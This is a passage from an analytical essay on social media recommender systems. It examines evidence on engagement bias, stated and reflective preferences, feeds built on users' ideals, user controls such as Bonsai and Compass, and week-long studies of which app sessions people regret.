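In their model, a post is worth u to the user. If its author belongs to another group, the user acts as though it were worth only u × (1 − b), where b is larger when people choose quickly. Suppose u is 2 and b is 0.25. The model then gives an 88% chance of engaging with a post from the user's own group and an 82% chance for an equally valuable post from another group. An algorithm that sorts by predicted engagement would always rank the first kind of post above the second, so the ranking can be much more biased than the users' clicks.

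In one experiment, researchers asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of recommendations by strangers, whose names were randomly assigned to signal race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a countdown in milliseconds, while others had fifteen minutes and a slow clock. Hurried participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for unhurried participants. An algorithm trained on the hurried choices also showed more bias than one trained on the unhurried choices.

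The laboratory evidence is mixed, however. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 753 white men, they found no significant preference for the participants' own group at either speed. Algorithms trained on those choices still favoured that group, especially when the choices were hurried. Agan and colleagues see this as a sign that algorithms can expose and magnify a bias too faint to detect in individual choices. But an algorithm can also turn a chance difference in a small dataset into a consistent pattern.

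They then audited Facebook, where 662 American users shared their screens over Zoom and rated friends' posts from 1 ("can skip") to 7 for how much they wanted to see them. Posts that users wanted more tended to rank higher in the News Feed. But among posts that users wanted equally, those by people of another race ranked lower. Posts by people of the user's own race that were rated in the bottom quarter ranked nearly as high as posts by people of another race that were rated in the next quarter up.

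"People You May Know", Facebook's list of suggested friends, showed no detectable bias of this kind. The researchers found the same contrast between the News Feed and friend suggestions in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims. In a separate survey, users said they thought harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. We would expect this pattern if the News Feed learns from quick reactions that reflect prejudices people would not act on if they took their time. The two systems differ in many other ways, though, so the audit can't isolate the effect of haste.

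Ranking by stated preference would therefore weaken favouritism towards friends of the user's own race on Facebook, while in the Twitter simulation it strengthened favouritism towards the user's own political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side on reflection as well as on impulse. Another possibility is that people are more willing to admit disliking their political opponents than preferring friends of their own race.

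### Choosing for other people

People's views on what platforms should promote are less partisan. Rathje, Robertson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 511 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, gender and race, for *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*. Respondents thought that divisive, negative and morally outraged posts tend to spread widely but should not. These answers reflect respondents' views on public life more than their tastes. Someone can enjoy reading about a celebrity's divorce and still think newspapers should print less gossip.

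*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared what American social media users aged 18 to 24 reacted to with what they said they wanted. Participants first spent a minute scrolling through a mock feed of eight posts, reacting as they normally would. They then saw eight new posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they would want in an ideal feed. They reacted to posts from reliable and unreliable sources at similar rates, but gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources.

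The study can't show how common this gap is, because Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people about it and excluded the four who did not have one, leaving a sample of 20. They also defined the gap loosely. Participants counted as having one if they reacted to a low-quality post but gave that type of content no more than one coin, and an equal division would have given each post only 1.25 coins.

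In the interviews, participants chose from 15 posts to design a news feed for one of three fictional young people: a liberal activist, an undecided eighteen-year-old or a conservative. They then compared it with a feed that ranked the same posts by their total engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement-ranked one less than random selections did, and they put more trustworthy sources near the top. Most participants preferred their own version, and one described the engagement-ranked feed as a "war zone".

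Four of the 20 people made feeds much like the engagement-ranked one. Two did so deliberately, because they imagined themselves working for a company that needed to hold people's attention. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which news sources were reliable. So even people who sincerely want accurate news may find it hard to act on that preference without help.

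These young people also included opposing political views, which users in the Twitter simulation had tended to reject. One put Fox News next to CNN so that the reader would not get only one kind of content. The small sample may explain part of the difference, but the tasks were also very different. It is easier to choose balanced content for a fictional eighteen-year-old than to accept an irritating tweet in one's own feed.

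### How far to trust the answers

Social desirability bias, the tendency to give respectable answers rather than true ones, may distort what users say in surveys. If users enjoy angry political tweets but are embarrassed to say so, they will rate them too low, and Milli and colleagues would find a gap between users' stated preferences and the algorithm's selections even if the algorithm showed users exactly what they wanted.

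If Twitter users had rated tweets to look fair-minded, they would presumably have said no to insults aimed at their opponents, yet the stated-preference feed kept nearly as many of these insults as the engagement-based feed. Embarrassment may still have lowered some ratings, but it evidently did not stop users from admitting to partisan tastes.

Agan and colleagues did not tell participants in their Facebook study that it was about race, and when they asked 50 of them to guess its purpose, none mentioned race. They also argue that if participants had wanted to look good, this should also have affected their answers about suggested friends, where the researchers found no bias. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the researchers asked how familiar each suggested friend was, not how much users wanted to add that person, and few people would feel pressure to exaggerate how well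 they know someone.

Kim and colleagues avoided labels such as "divisive" and asked participants to choose for somebody else, so that nobody had to defend their own habits. They also found that participants' coin allocations matched their later feeds better than they matched the engagement-ranked feed. But even without labels, anyone can tell that a fact-checking site is more respectable than a conspiracy page. Participants who wanted to make a good impression could have done so in both tasks, and the results would still have agreed.

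People may also answer honestly and be wrong about themselves. A man might ask for long reports on science and then scroll past every one. This is a serious problem for questions about an ideal feed. It is less serious for the Twitter survey, because users had just read the tweet they were judging, though they still had to guess whether they would want more like it. Researchers could test people's answers by giving them the feed they asked for and seeing whether they are still glad of it weeks later. Clicks can't show whether they were right, because someone who ignores the science reports may be making the choice he hoped the new feed would help him avoid.

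Some preferences may not exist until someone asks about them. One of Kim and colleagues' participants said that many users "don't have a strong preference", and another said that a person might feel liberal on some days and "something else" on others. If people reject the other side's tweets one at a time but include its news when they design a whole feed, they may have no settled preference about opposing views for a survey to uncover.

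Behaviour depends on the setting too. In Agan and colleagues' first experiment, time pressure made people rely more on a stranger's name when choosing a film. A company that uses clicks because survey answers are unstable is therefore favouring what people do in one setting, usually a hurried one. Kim and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to find out what people "truly" prefer, but argue that answers given with time to think come closer. That argument supports their own hour-long interviews more than it supports quick yes-or-no answers about a long series of tweets.

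Even sincere and stable ratings can be a poor guide to what benefits people. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 1,500 participants often rated high-engagement posts as insightful, even though those posts led them to less accurate beliefs. A platform that ranked posts by how insightful users found them could have promoted many of the same posts.

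## Reflective preferences, and feeds built to follow them

A person can rate a post honestly and still disapprove of her own taste for it. She may sincerely ask for more celebrity gossip while wishing she cared less about celebrities. Some philosophers and designers therefore want feeds to follow the preferences people endorse on reflection.

### Why endorsement might matter

Harry Frankfurt's best-known example of someone at odds with his own desires is a drug addict who hates his addiction. He craves the drug, wants not to act on the craving, and takes the drug anyway. Frankfurt calls him a "passive bystander to the forces that move him", a phrase Brown quotes. Frankfurt contrasts him with a willing addict, who has the same craving but is glad to have it.

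Frankfurt denies that the drug is what the unwilling addict really wants, even though the craving may be his strongest desire. His reason is that people have many urges they did not choose, and make some of them their own by endorsing them. The willing addict acts on a desire he endorses when he takes the drug, while the unwilling addict is, in Frankfurt's words, "estranged from himself". Both may buy the same dose on the same day, so nobody could distinguish them by their purchases.

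Brown argues that recommender systems have the same difficulty. A user may watch a video for twelve seconds because she enjoys it, because she is hate-watching it, or because her husband started talking to her while it played, and the system records the same twelve seconds in each case. Brown adds that stopping at a flashy video is barely a decision. On this view, feeds frustrate second-order desires "by design", because they learn from data that carry little information about those desires.

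The example does not support so strong a conclusion. A single view is ambiguous, but a platform has thousands of them, and a husband's interruptions will fall on all kinds of video and average out. Someone who thinks certain videos are a waste of time may also show it in her behaviour, for instance by closing the app when it prompts her to stop. A platform can't use behaviour to tell a willing user from an unwilling one who acts in exactly the same way. But a feed that ignores second-order desires frustrates them only when they conflict with what the person watches, and Brown's argument does not show how often that happens.

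### When a feed helps people understand themselves

Brown also argues that recommendations can help people discover what they want to endorse. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a playlist described as "sapphic". Friends and parents often help people understand themselves, and a system trained on someone's behaviour can pick up patterns that their friends have missed.

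The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to letting algorithms settle such questions. If a wristband indicates that its wearer is angry and she simply believes it, she has given up a judgement that was hers to make. Brown replies that Netflix's recommendations prompted House to ask a question, which she then answered for herself rather than deferring to Netflix.

Such prompts can mislead, however. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She infers that she behaves like a conservative, and limits contact with her conservative relatives to resist this tendency. But the system chose the posts mainly because of the London neighbourhood where she lives. Brown wants platforms to explain their recommendations, and in particular to say whether "users like you" means people who behave like Farah or people who live near her.

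Giving users more control could also prevent discoveries like House's. If Spotify had played only what she asked for, she would probably never have found the playlist. Brown suggests that controls should show users what the system has inferred about them and let them say whether they want more content based on it.

### Testing the standard on cases

Reflective preferences need not be respectable. Suppose a nurse comes home from a twelve-hour shift and watches three hours of a trashy dating show. She knows it is silly, has considered whether she minds, and doesn't. By Frankfurt's standard, she really wants to watch the show, so a feed that followed her reflective preferences would offer her more of it. A company that replaced the show with documentaries for her own good would be imposing its own taste.

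Guilt makes the standard harder to apply. A man might watch clips about romance novels most evenings but wish he didn't enjoy them, because his friends sneer at the genre. Like the unwilling addict, he has a desire he wants to be rid of, so by a simple test of endorsement, his feed should stop showing him the clips. Yet his wish to stop enjoying them seems to be his friends' rather than his own. Brown's lawyer got her desire to practise law from her parents, whereas the desire this man got from his friends is a desire to be rid of another one.

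One could ask instead whether the man would still disapprove of his taste once he understood where the disapproval came from. The disapproval can't be dismissed just because he got it from his friends, since people learn most of their standards from others, and Brown counts friends' advice as a help in becoming oneself. The platform should keep showing him the clips if he traced the shame to his friends and laughed at it, and stop if he decided that they had a point. It could not learn which he would do from a one-question survey.

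Someone may also get her standards from the feed itself. Suppose a student sees productivity videos every day for a year. She now wishes she didn't want idle afternoons, and asks for more of the videos. She stands by the request even after a friend points out where the idea came from. Both versions of the test then imply that the feed is giving her what she really wants, although she learned from the feed how to judge it.

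House's new desires also came partly from a feed, and few people would object to them. Perhaps the difference is that House learned something true about herself, whereas the student may have absorbed a message through repetition. Finding out requires knowing more about the student than what she endorses, perhaps including how she would want her wants to change, so endorsement can't be the whole standard.

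### Which self decides

Frankfurt's account also faces a regress, because a person can disapprove of a second-order desire too. A woman might want to scroll, wish she didn't want to, and wish she were less strict with herself. If a desire needs endorsement to have authority, her wish not to want to scroll seems to need a third-order endorsement, which needs a fourth, and so on. Frankfurt answers that a person can end the series by making a decision. He writes that a person "constitutes himself" by identifying with a desire.

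People do settle such questions by deciding, but that doesn't explain why the decision has authority. The woman may make it when she is tired or ashamed. Designers face this problem in practice because they have to choose when to ask users what they want. A user's answer on Sunday morning may differ from the one she would have given on Friday night, and neither is obviously her real preference.

Critics can also object that serving reflective preferences is paternalistic. A company that hides a video because the user would disapprove of watching it is overruling her, and may have guessed wrong. A defender can reply that the company is applying the user's own standard, whereas a public-health campaign sets one standard for everybody. This reply is convincing if she set the rule herself and can cancel it, but weaker if a model has inferred her ideals from other people's data.

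Impulsive enjoyment may deserve some weight, though Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives it none. People planning an evening can underestimate how tired they will be or how much they will want to be silly. If impulsive enjoyment does count, a good feed will sometimes go against the user's plan. Experiments can't determine how much weight it deserves, but they can measure how much enjoyment people lose when a feed follows their ideals.

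### Recommending what people ideally want

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) ran such an experiment in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They first asked 898 people to react to 52 posts of news articles and to rate how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each article. They then trained models to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from a person's reactions to the other 42.

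In the main study, 6,488 new participants reacted to the 42 posts. The researchers then recommended one of the ten remaining articles to each person. Depending on the group, this was the article the model predicted the person would most actually want to read, the one it predicted they would most ideally want to read, or a random one. Participants chose between the recommended article and one drawn at random from the ten. Everyone then had to read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen, so that the researchers could compare reactions.

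For example, the algorithm for ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the one for actual preferences was more likely to recommend an article about a salacious paternity scandal. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two algorithms would have picked different articles. All figures except the percentages are averages on a seven-point scale.

| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
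|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who received the ideal recommendation also said they would pay about 19% more per month for the service, though they enjoyed the article less. The algorithms based on actual and ideal preferences often agreed on the best article, doing so for roughly four in ten people if the three groups were about equal in size.

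The experiment is good evidence that a model can predict people's ideals well enough to change how they feel about a recommendation. It is weaker evidence that a feed built this way would make them better off, because each person read only one article and didn't have to come back. Participants may also have felt that finance tips should have done them good. A quick rating of what someone would "ideally" read may reflect guilt picked up from others as easily as a considered preference, so the man who is ashamed of romance novels would probably give them a low score.

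### What platforms use besides engagement

Large platforms already rank partly by signals other than engagement. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public evidence in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, after a one-day workshop whose 18 participants included people from seven large platforms. Companies score posts for quality, using paid raters or automated classifiers. They also ask small random samples of users about individual posts, for example whether a post was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms used surveys of this kind.

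Few users see a given survey, so a model predicts how everyone else would have answered. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation. Even so, when Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

Survey answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. People rarely give less than 4 out of 5, so YouTube once offered a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Companies can also choose a question because it gives convenient answers. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Demoting the posts that scored badly may well have been right, but in such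 cases the company decides what to demote before users give their opinion.

### Inferring value from return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose a way to learn what users value without asking them. The researchers, who work at Meta, assume that every session makes further visits more likely for two reasons. Moreish content creates an impulse to come back that fades quickly, while worthwhile content has a longer-lasting effect. In their model, the rate at which a user visits at time t is:

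λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

The sum covers all past sessions, s is the time since each one, and μ is the user's baseline rate of visits. A session triggers α₁ extra visits on average through impulse and α₂ through lasting value. β₁ and β₂ measure how fast these two effects fade, with β₁ larger than β₂. In most of the simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, so after one unit of time 2% of the impulsive effect remains, compared with 37% of the lasting one. Since α₁ and α₂ depend on what the user saw, the system can learn which kinds of content have a lasting effect and rank content by that effect alone.

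Agarwal and colleagues prove that, if their assumptions hold and the two effects fade at different speeds, enough data will separate them. In their simulations, ranking by lasting value gave users the most value possible. Ranking by impulse and value combined gave them little more than half as much, even when the two conflicted only mildly.

The simulated users followed the model's assumptions exactly, but real people may not. One simulation used about a million sessions from a single user, which would take 280 years at ten visits a day, although a company could pool data from similar people. More fundamentally, the model leaves out long-term addiction. If a craving kept bringing someone back for months, the system would wrongly count those visits as evidence of lasting value, as it would the unwilling addict's visits to his dealer.

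### The controls that users have

Platforms can avoid some of this guesswork by letting people say what they want. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" lets users choose topics, starting from their activity in the app (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). Since June 2026, they have been able to add or remove interests across the main feed, Reels and the Explore page (Ziyauddin, 2026, *Instagram Introduces 'Your Algorithm'*), but they still could not ask for more posts from accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). Later that month, Instagram was testing new ways to reach the feature, but these also left out some of users' biggest requests, according to Hutchinson (2026, *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*).

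Facebook and Instagram also put a small X on posts, which lets users remove a post and signal to the system that they didn't like it. The platform X has a "not interested" button and a separate feed of followed accounts.

Few people use such controls. In an interview with Tech Policy Press, Stray put the figure at 1% or 2% of users. Research on Twitter in 2022 found that 1% to 10% of users opted out of the algorithmic feed. Platforms can raise these figures by prompting people or making a control easier to find, and one platform increased participation up to tenfold, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

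Low use of an optional setting does not prove that people are content with the default. An internal Meta document from 2021 compared two versions of a setting that hides the number of likes. When users had to switch it on, 0.72% did. When it was on by default, 35% left it on. Most people switched it off, evidently because they preferred to see the numbers, but the opt-in rate alone would greatly underestimate how many were willing to do without them.

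There is little evidence on whether the controls work, and it is mixed. In 2022, Facebook found that using clicks on the X in its ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%. That test shows that the clicks help a company improve its feeds overall, but it does not show how much one person's clicks change her own feed. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that negative feedback has limited impact on YouTube. It adds that users often find it hard to see what the buttons do, which gives them little reason to keep pressing them.

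### Feeds that users write themselves

*Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) lets people describe a feed in ordinary language. A Bluesky user might ask for thoughtful posts about climate policy and no party politics. A language model turns the request into a list of sources and rules, which the user can edit. It then scores each post from 0 to 10 against the rules and drops any that score 0. The user also sets how much relevance, recency and popularity count. The system does not learn from the user's own clicks.

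Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days. They discovered new material and filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts. But making a feed took more effort than they were used to, and some found it a strain. The study had no comparison group. Seven annotators also checked samples of posts against the users' written instructions. They rated 70% of the posts relevant and 16% not relevant, and said Bonsai should have excluded another 7%. These ratings show how well Bonsai followed the instructions, but the instructions may not have captured what the users would want on reflection.

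Barua and colleagues wanted to reduce the effort and stop people from forgetting their own rules. They built Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that prompts people with questions while they watch. If someone dislikes a video-game clip after watching several, Compass offers to create a rule to avoid such clips. When it can't determine whether a video fits a rule, it prompts the user to decide. If fewer than 6% of recent videos match something the user wants more of, it searches for suitable ones, then plays and likes them in a background tab. Because YouTube learns from behaviour, this simulates someone who already watches what the user says she wants to watch. Compass also inserts and removes videos directly.

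The researchers tested Compass on 15 people, who used it for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Eight had the full system. The other seven had a manual version, in which they had to remember to revise their rules and press a button to realign the feed.

| | Compass | Manual version | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinements to rules, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Videos matching a "see more" rule | 49.3% | 20.3% | Yes |
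| Watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% | Yes |
| Feeling of control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 | Yes |
| Ease of use (out of 100) | 84.1 | 83.2 | No |
| Scrolling with a purpose | Higher | Lower | No |
| Time well spent | Higher | Lower | No |

The groups also did not differ significantly in how aware they felt of what they were watching, how varied their feeds were, or how much they saw of what they wanted to avoid. The last result is unsurprising, because both versions hid videos that matched an "avoid" rule.

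Most of the significant results show that Compass did what Barua and colleagues built it to do. It inserted 107 matching videos and ran its background simulation about 21 times per person, compared with 6 times in the manual version, so the feeds were bound to contain more matches. Feeling that one's time was well spent is closer to what a reflective feed is for, but the difference on that measure could be due to chance. With only 15 people, the study could also easily have missed a real benefit.

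Most of the rules were not high-minded. They included "Champions League" and the sitcom "Malcolm in the Middle", and the nurse's dating show would be a typical choice. Compass users added 18 of their 80 rules directly from the feed, where the system suggests rules based on what they have been watching. These suggestions save effort, but they also give the software some influence over the preferences it is meant to follow. People did very little without reminders. One person with the manual version forgot it existed and called it "out of sight, out of mind".

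### The cost in engagement

In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, people were nearly a quarter less likely to accept a recommendation based on their ideals, a large drop for a company that sells advertising. Evidence from quality signals suggests that some such losses are temporary. When Facebook removed many of the quality terms from some users' rankings, those users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

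Those tests used the companies' own judgements of quality, so they can't show that a feed based on users' ideals would recover in the same way. Even if it would, a company might never find out. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, told Tech Policy Press that it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept worse figures now for a benefit in two years. According to Cunningham and colleagues, experiments used to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks. YouTube's demotion of trashy videos would probably have failed such a test.

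## What users regret, and what regret shows

Khambatta and colleagues asked people how they felt about an article just after reading it. Other researchers have followed people through a week of ordinary phone use and asked which sessions they regretted. People regret a session when they decide afterwards that it wasn't worth it and that they should have spent the time differently. If users often feel this way, a company can hardly cite heavy use alone as proof that it gives them what they want. Nir Eyal, who wrote a guide to building habit-forming products, has proposed a "regret test" for designers, as Cho, Choi and colleagues note in *Reflect, not Regret* (2021).

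People can regret a session, a habit or a whole period of their lives, and none of these implies the others. Someone who checks an app for a minute ninety times a day may regret a habit that takes an hour and a half a day without regretting any single check. Someone else may regret one night of scrolling but be happy with how she generally uses the app.

Regret also differs from guilt, which is the feeling of having done something wrong. A woman raised to believe that idleness is a vice may feel guilty about an evening of videos and still be glad she watched them. A man who spent a sunny afternoon on dull videos may regret it without thinking he did anything wrong. Surveys rarely separate the two. Some of Cho and colleagues' participants said they regretted using their phones during meals because it broke a social norm, which sounds more like guilt.

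### Asking soon after the session

If researchers ask someone in June about her phone use in May, she will probably give her general opinion of her phone, because she can't remember individual sessions. Experience sampling reduces this problem by asking short questions many times, close to the events. Three research teams have each used it for a week to study regret.

Cho and colleagues recruited 29 Android users in South Korea. A tracking app recorded which of 43 features they used in Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and KakaoTalk, the country's dominant messaging app. After some sessions, the tracking app showed them a timeline, and they marked the parts they regretted.

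In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked 17 people in the United States why they were opening an app, then took a screenshot every five seconds while they used it. Each evening, participants looked through the screenshots and rated how strongly they agreed that they regretted each session. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) also gave participants an $80 smartwatch to test whether measurements taken before a session could predict regret.

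| | Cho and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Ahmed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 29, aged 19–27 | 17, aged 18–54 | 21, aged 18–33 |
| Sessions judged | 4,069 | 3,946 (all kinds of app) | 1,445 |
| Time of judgement | Within 5 minutes | From 8 p.m. that day | Within an hour |
| Form of answer | Marked the parts they regretted | Scale from 1 to 7 | Scale from 1 to 7 |

Someone who judges a session within five minutes of finishing it remembers it well but may not yet know its effects, such as lost sleep. By evening she knows more, but a bad day may also have made her judge the morning's scrolling more harshly.

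### Which sessions people regret

Participants in Cho and colleagues' study regretted at least part of 26.5% of the sessions they judged, and all of about 11%. The share regretted at least in part was 41.9% for Instagram, 33.2% for Facebook, 22.0% for YouTube and 18.1% for KakaoTalk. The researchers deliberately spread their questions across the four apps, although people opened KakaoTalk more often than the other three combined. Weighting each app by how often people opened it lowers the 26.5% figure to about 25%.

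People regretted looking at things more than messaging, searching or posting. They also regretted Instagram's Stories more than ordinary posts from the accounts they followed, though the content was similar. Stories disappear after 24 hours, which creates an urge to view them right away. One participant described pressing "next" again and again "to just waste time". Recommended posts did not always lead to regret. A participant who liked dancing was glad of the dance videos Instagram suggested.

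Guo and colleagues found that people's reasons for opening an app predicted how much they would regret it. People regretted it most when they had no specific goal, and next most when they meant to browse social media. They regretted it less when they wanted entertainment or information, less still when they wanted to communicate, and least when they wanted to get something done.

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify what people were doing in 34,313 screenshots from Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat, TikTok and Reddit. It agreed with human coders about 80% of the time. People most regretted sessions spent mainly on recommended posts or comments, and least regretted those spent searching or messaging. Sessions spent on posts from followed accounts fell in between. Time spent on recommended posts and comments still predicted regret after the researchers controlled for the session's length,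 the reason for it and the app. In the same analysis, the app itself did not significantly predict regret, though the result was close to the threshold for significance.

Rankings of apps by regret should be treated with caution. Ahmed and colleagues' participants regretted YouTube sessions most, with an average of 3.80 out of 7, whereas Cho and colleagues' participants regretted YouTube about half as often as Instagram. People use the same app in different ways, and a few heavy users can change the average in a group this small.

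### Losing one's purpose and losing track of time

People often complain that they open Instagram to answer a friend and end up watching strangers. When Guo and colleagues' participants opened a social media app to communicate, only 37% of the screenshots showed them doing so. The researchers conclude that people deviated from their purpose more than 60% of the time, but this probably overstates the problem, because about 12% of the screenshots showed advertisements, notifications or something unclear. Another 7% showed shared posts, which could include a link the friend had sent. Recommended posts, posts from followed accounts and comments made up about 41%.

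Drifting also added little to people's regret, as the averages show.

| Type of session | Sessions | Average regret (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Meant to communicate and did nothing else | 46 | 2.87 |
| Meant to communicate but also did other things | 90 | 3.02 |
| Meant to browse social media | 181 | 3.95 |

People regretted sessions they started in order to browse far more than sessions in which they drifted away from a conversation. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who have answered their friend feel satisfied overall, even if they then browse for a while. Even if they're wrong about that, diversion from messaging can't account for most of the regret over browsing. The figures fit better with the conflict Frankfurt described, in which people want to browse and wish they didn't want to.

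Ahmed and colleagues found that regret was more strongly linked to spending more time than intended than to the length of the session. After each session, participants said whether they had spent less or more time than they intended. Their answers accounted for about 23% of the variation in regret, compared with 4% for actual length. When both measures were included in one statistical model, the estimated effect of length halved, while that of overrunning barely changed. People may therefore regret a planned hour less than fifteen minutes they hadn't intended to spend.

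The link may be weaker than it looks, because participants answered both questions after the session. Someone who already regrets a session may decide that she never meant to stay so long. On average, people also reported staying only slightly longer than they intended (4.19 on a scale with a midpoint of 4), and half the sessions lasted less than 90 seconds. Experiments in which people set their own limits in advance test self-control more strictly.

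### Predicting regret before a session

Ahmed and colleagues trained models to predict regret from information available before each session, such as the time of day, the previous day's screen time and the user's step count. If an ordinary phone can predict which sessions its owner will regret, a company with far more data presumably could too, and would have less excuse for ignoring the problem.

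The measure of success was how often a model gave a regretted session a higher risk than another session by the same person. Guessing would score 50%. For people not in its training data, the model scored 54% with phone data and 57% with watch data. After training on some of a person's own sessions, it scored 73% with phone data and 74% with both. That average depends on a few people who were easy to predict, since the model reached 70% for only 5 of the 19 people with usable watch data.

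Even the better figures may overstate how well a model can predict regret. The researchers chose the test sessions at random from the whole week, so a model could be trained on one session and tested on another from the same day. They also counted a session as regretted if its rating was above that person's median, so a 2 counted as regret for someone who gave most sessions a 1.

Companies may still be able to predict regret. The researchers collected no data on what people watched, and they point out that much of what determines regret happens during the session. Platforms record what their users watch and could ask a sample of them about regret, as some platforms already ask whether a post was worth their time.

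### Looking back on the teenage years

When people judge a whole period of their lives, social media seems to matter less. Eoin Whelan, an Irish researcher, asked 389 people aged 20 to 24 who had used social media as teenagers how much they regretted 20 aspects of those years. Spending too much time on social media ranked 13th, according to Chris Ferguson's account in Marginal Revolution's *Do teens regret their social media use?* The strongest regrets were not sticking up for oneself, being too self-conscious, not documenting memories, not learning practical skills and not getting help with mental health. Women ranked social media 11th, slightly higher than men did.

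Social media's rank of 13th is useful evidence against the claim that it is the great regret of a generation. But a rank depends on what else is on the list, and the 13th-strongest regret could still be serious.

Time may also have changed what people regret. The psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec, whom Guo and colleagues cite, found that people regret their actions more in the short term but their failures to act more in the long term. Four of the top five regrets in Whelan's study are failures to act, whereas spending time on social media is an action. Almost any teenage pastime might rank low for the same reason. Some effects of social media use could also appear elsewhere on the list, since a teenager who spent every evening on TikTok might later regret not having learned to cook.

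Ferguson notes that regret over social media did not predict life satisfaction, and suggests that it may be more a symptom of current panics than of anything important. But only two of the 20 regrets, over not working harder at school and not exercising, predicted lower satisfaction, so the same reasoning would make regret over not getting help with mental health unimportant too. A regret can also be justified without making someone unhappy. *The relationship between life regrets and well-being*, a systematic review of 31 studies, found that life regrets were consistently associated with lower wellbeing, but unhappy people may find more to regret.

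### Wishing that nobody had invented it

Polls of the general public avoid tiny samples but ask different questions. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch worked with the Harris Poll to ask a representative sample of 1,006 Americans aged 18 to 27 whether they wished various products had never been invented. Willison (2025) quotes their results.

| Product | Wish it had never been invented |
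|---|---|
| X | 50% |
| TikTok | 47% |
| Snapchat | 43% |
| Facebook | 37% |
| Instagram | 34% |
| Netflix, YouTube and the internet | Under 20% each |

With a sample this size, chance would usually move a figure by no more than about three percentage points. The New York Times opinion essay *Gen Z Has Regrets* argues that one way to measure a product's value is to ask whether its users wish it didn't exist. People who use a hairbrush or a bicycle every day rarely do, but regret and resentment are common among people who smoke or gamble.

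The comparison is suggestive, but people can wish a product did not exist for reasons unrelated to addiction. A commuter who drives every day may wish that nobody had invented the car, because of the traffic and the smoke. Someone may enjoy using X and still think it has ruined politics. Others may be in a collective trap, using an app only because their friends do when they would prefer that nobody used it.

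Regret over sessions can therefore be low for a product that many people wish away and high for one that few do. X was the product that young adults most often wished away, but Ahmed and colleagues' participants gave their sessions on X an average regret of only 2.53, one of the lowest for any app. YouTube was among the least resented products in the poll but had the most regretted sessions in the study. The contrast may be partly due to chance, because the study included few sessions on X and surveyed different people from the poll, but a person can easily regret two hours of YouTube without wishing YouTube away.

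The other questions in a poll also affect how people answer. MediaPost's *Social Regrets* reports that the same poll asked about the effects of smartphones and about reforms to address addiction. If those questions came first, they may have put respondents in a critical mood. In the poll, 57% gave at least some support to parents who keep smartphones from their children until high school.

In a newer Pew Research Center survey that asked about people's own habits, 28% of teenage TikTok users said they spend too much time there, according to Techdirt's April 2026 article *The Kids Are (Mostly) Alright*. Among parents asked about their teenagers, the figure was 44%. Parents may notice a problem that teenagers don't admit, or may have absorbed more of the public alarm. The complaint is also mild, since a person might want to cut an hour to forty minutes and value the forty minutes highly.

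### From regret to a charge against the platform

Guo and colleagues argue from their results that users' decisions to engage are "not always a reflection of their intrinsic desires". The reasoning is that people regret much of what they do on platforms, and that their later judgement is better evidence of what they want than their behaviour at the time. If so, a platform that prolongs sessions people regret fails to serve them.

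The three week-long studies had only 67 participants between them, so they don't establish how common regret is among other users. Most participants were young, and two of the groups were mostly students. Cho and colleagues required daily use of at least three of the apps, while Ahmed and colleagues looked for people who spent more than an hour or two a day on social media. About 17% of Ahmed and colleagues' sessions came from one participant. People in both South Korea and the United States regretted passive viewing more than messaging or searching, which makes that general pattern more trustworthy than the rates of regret.

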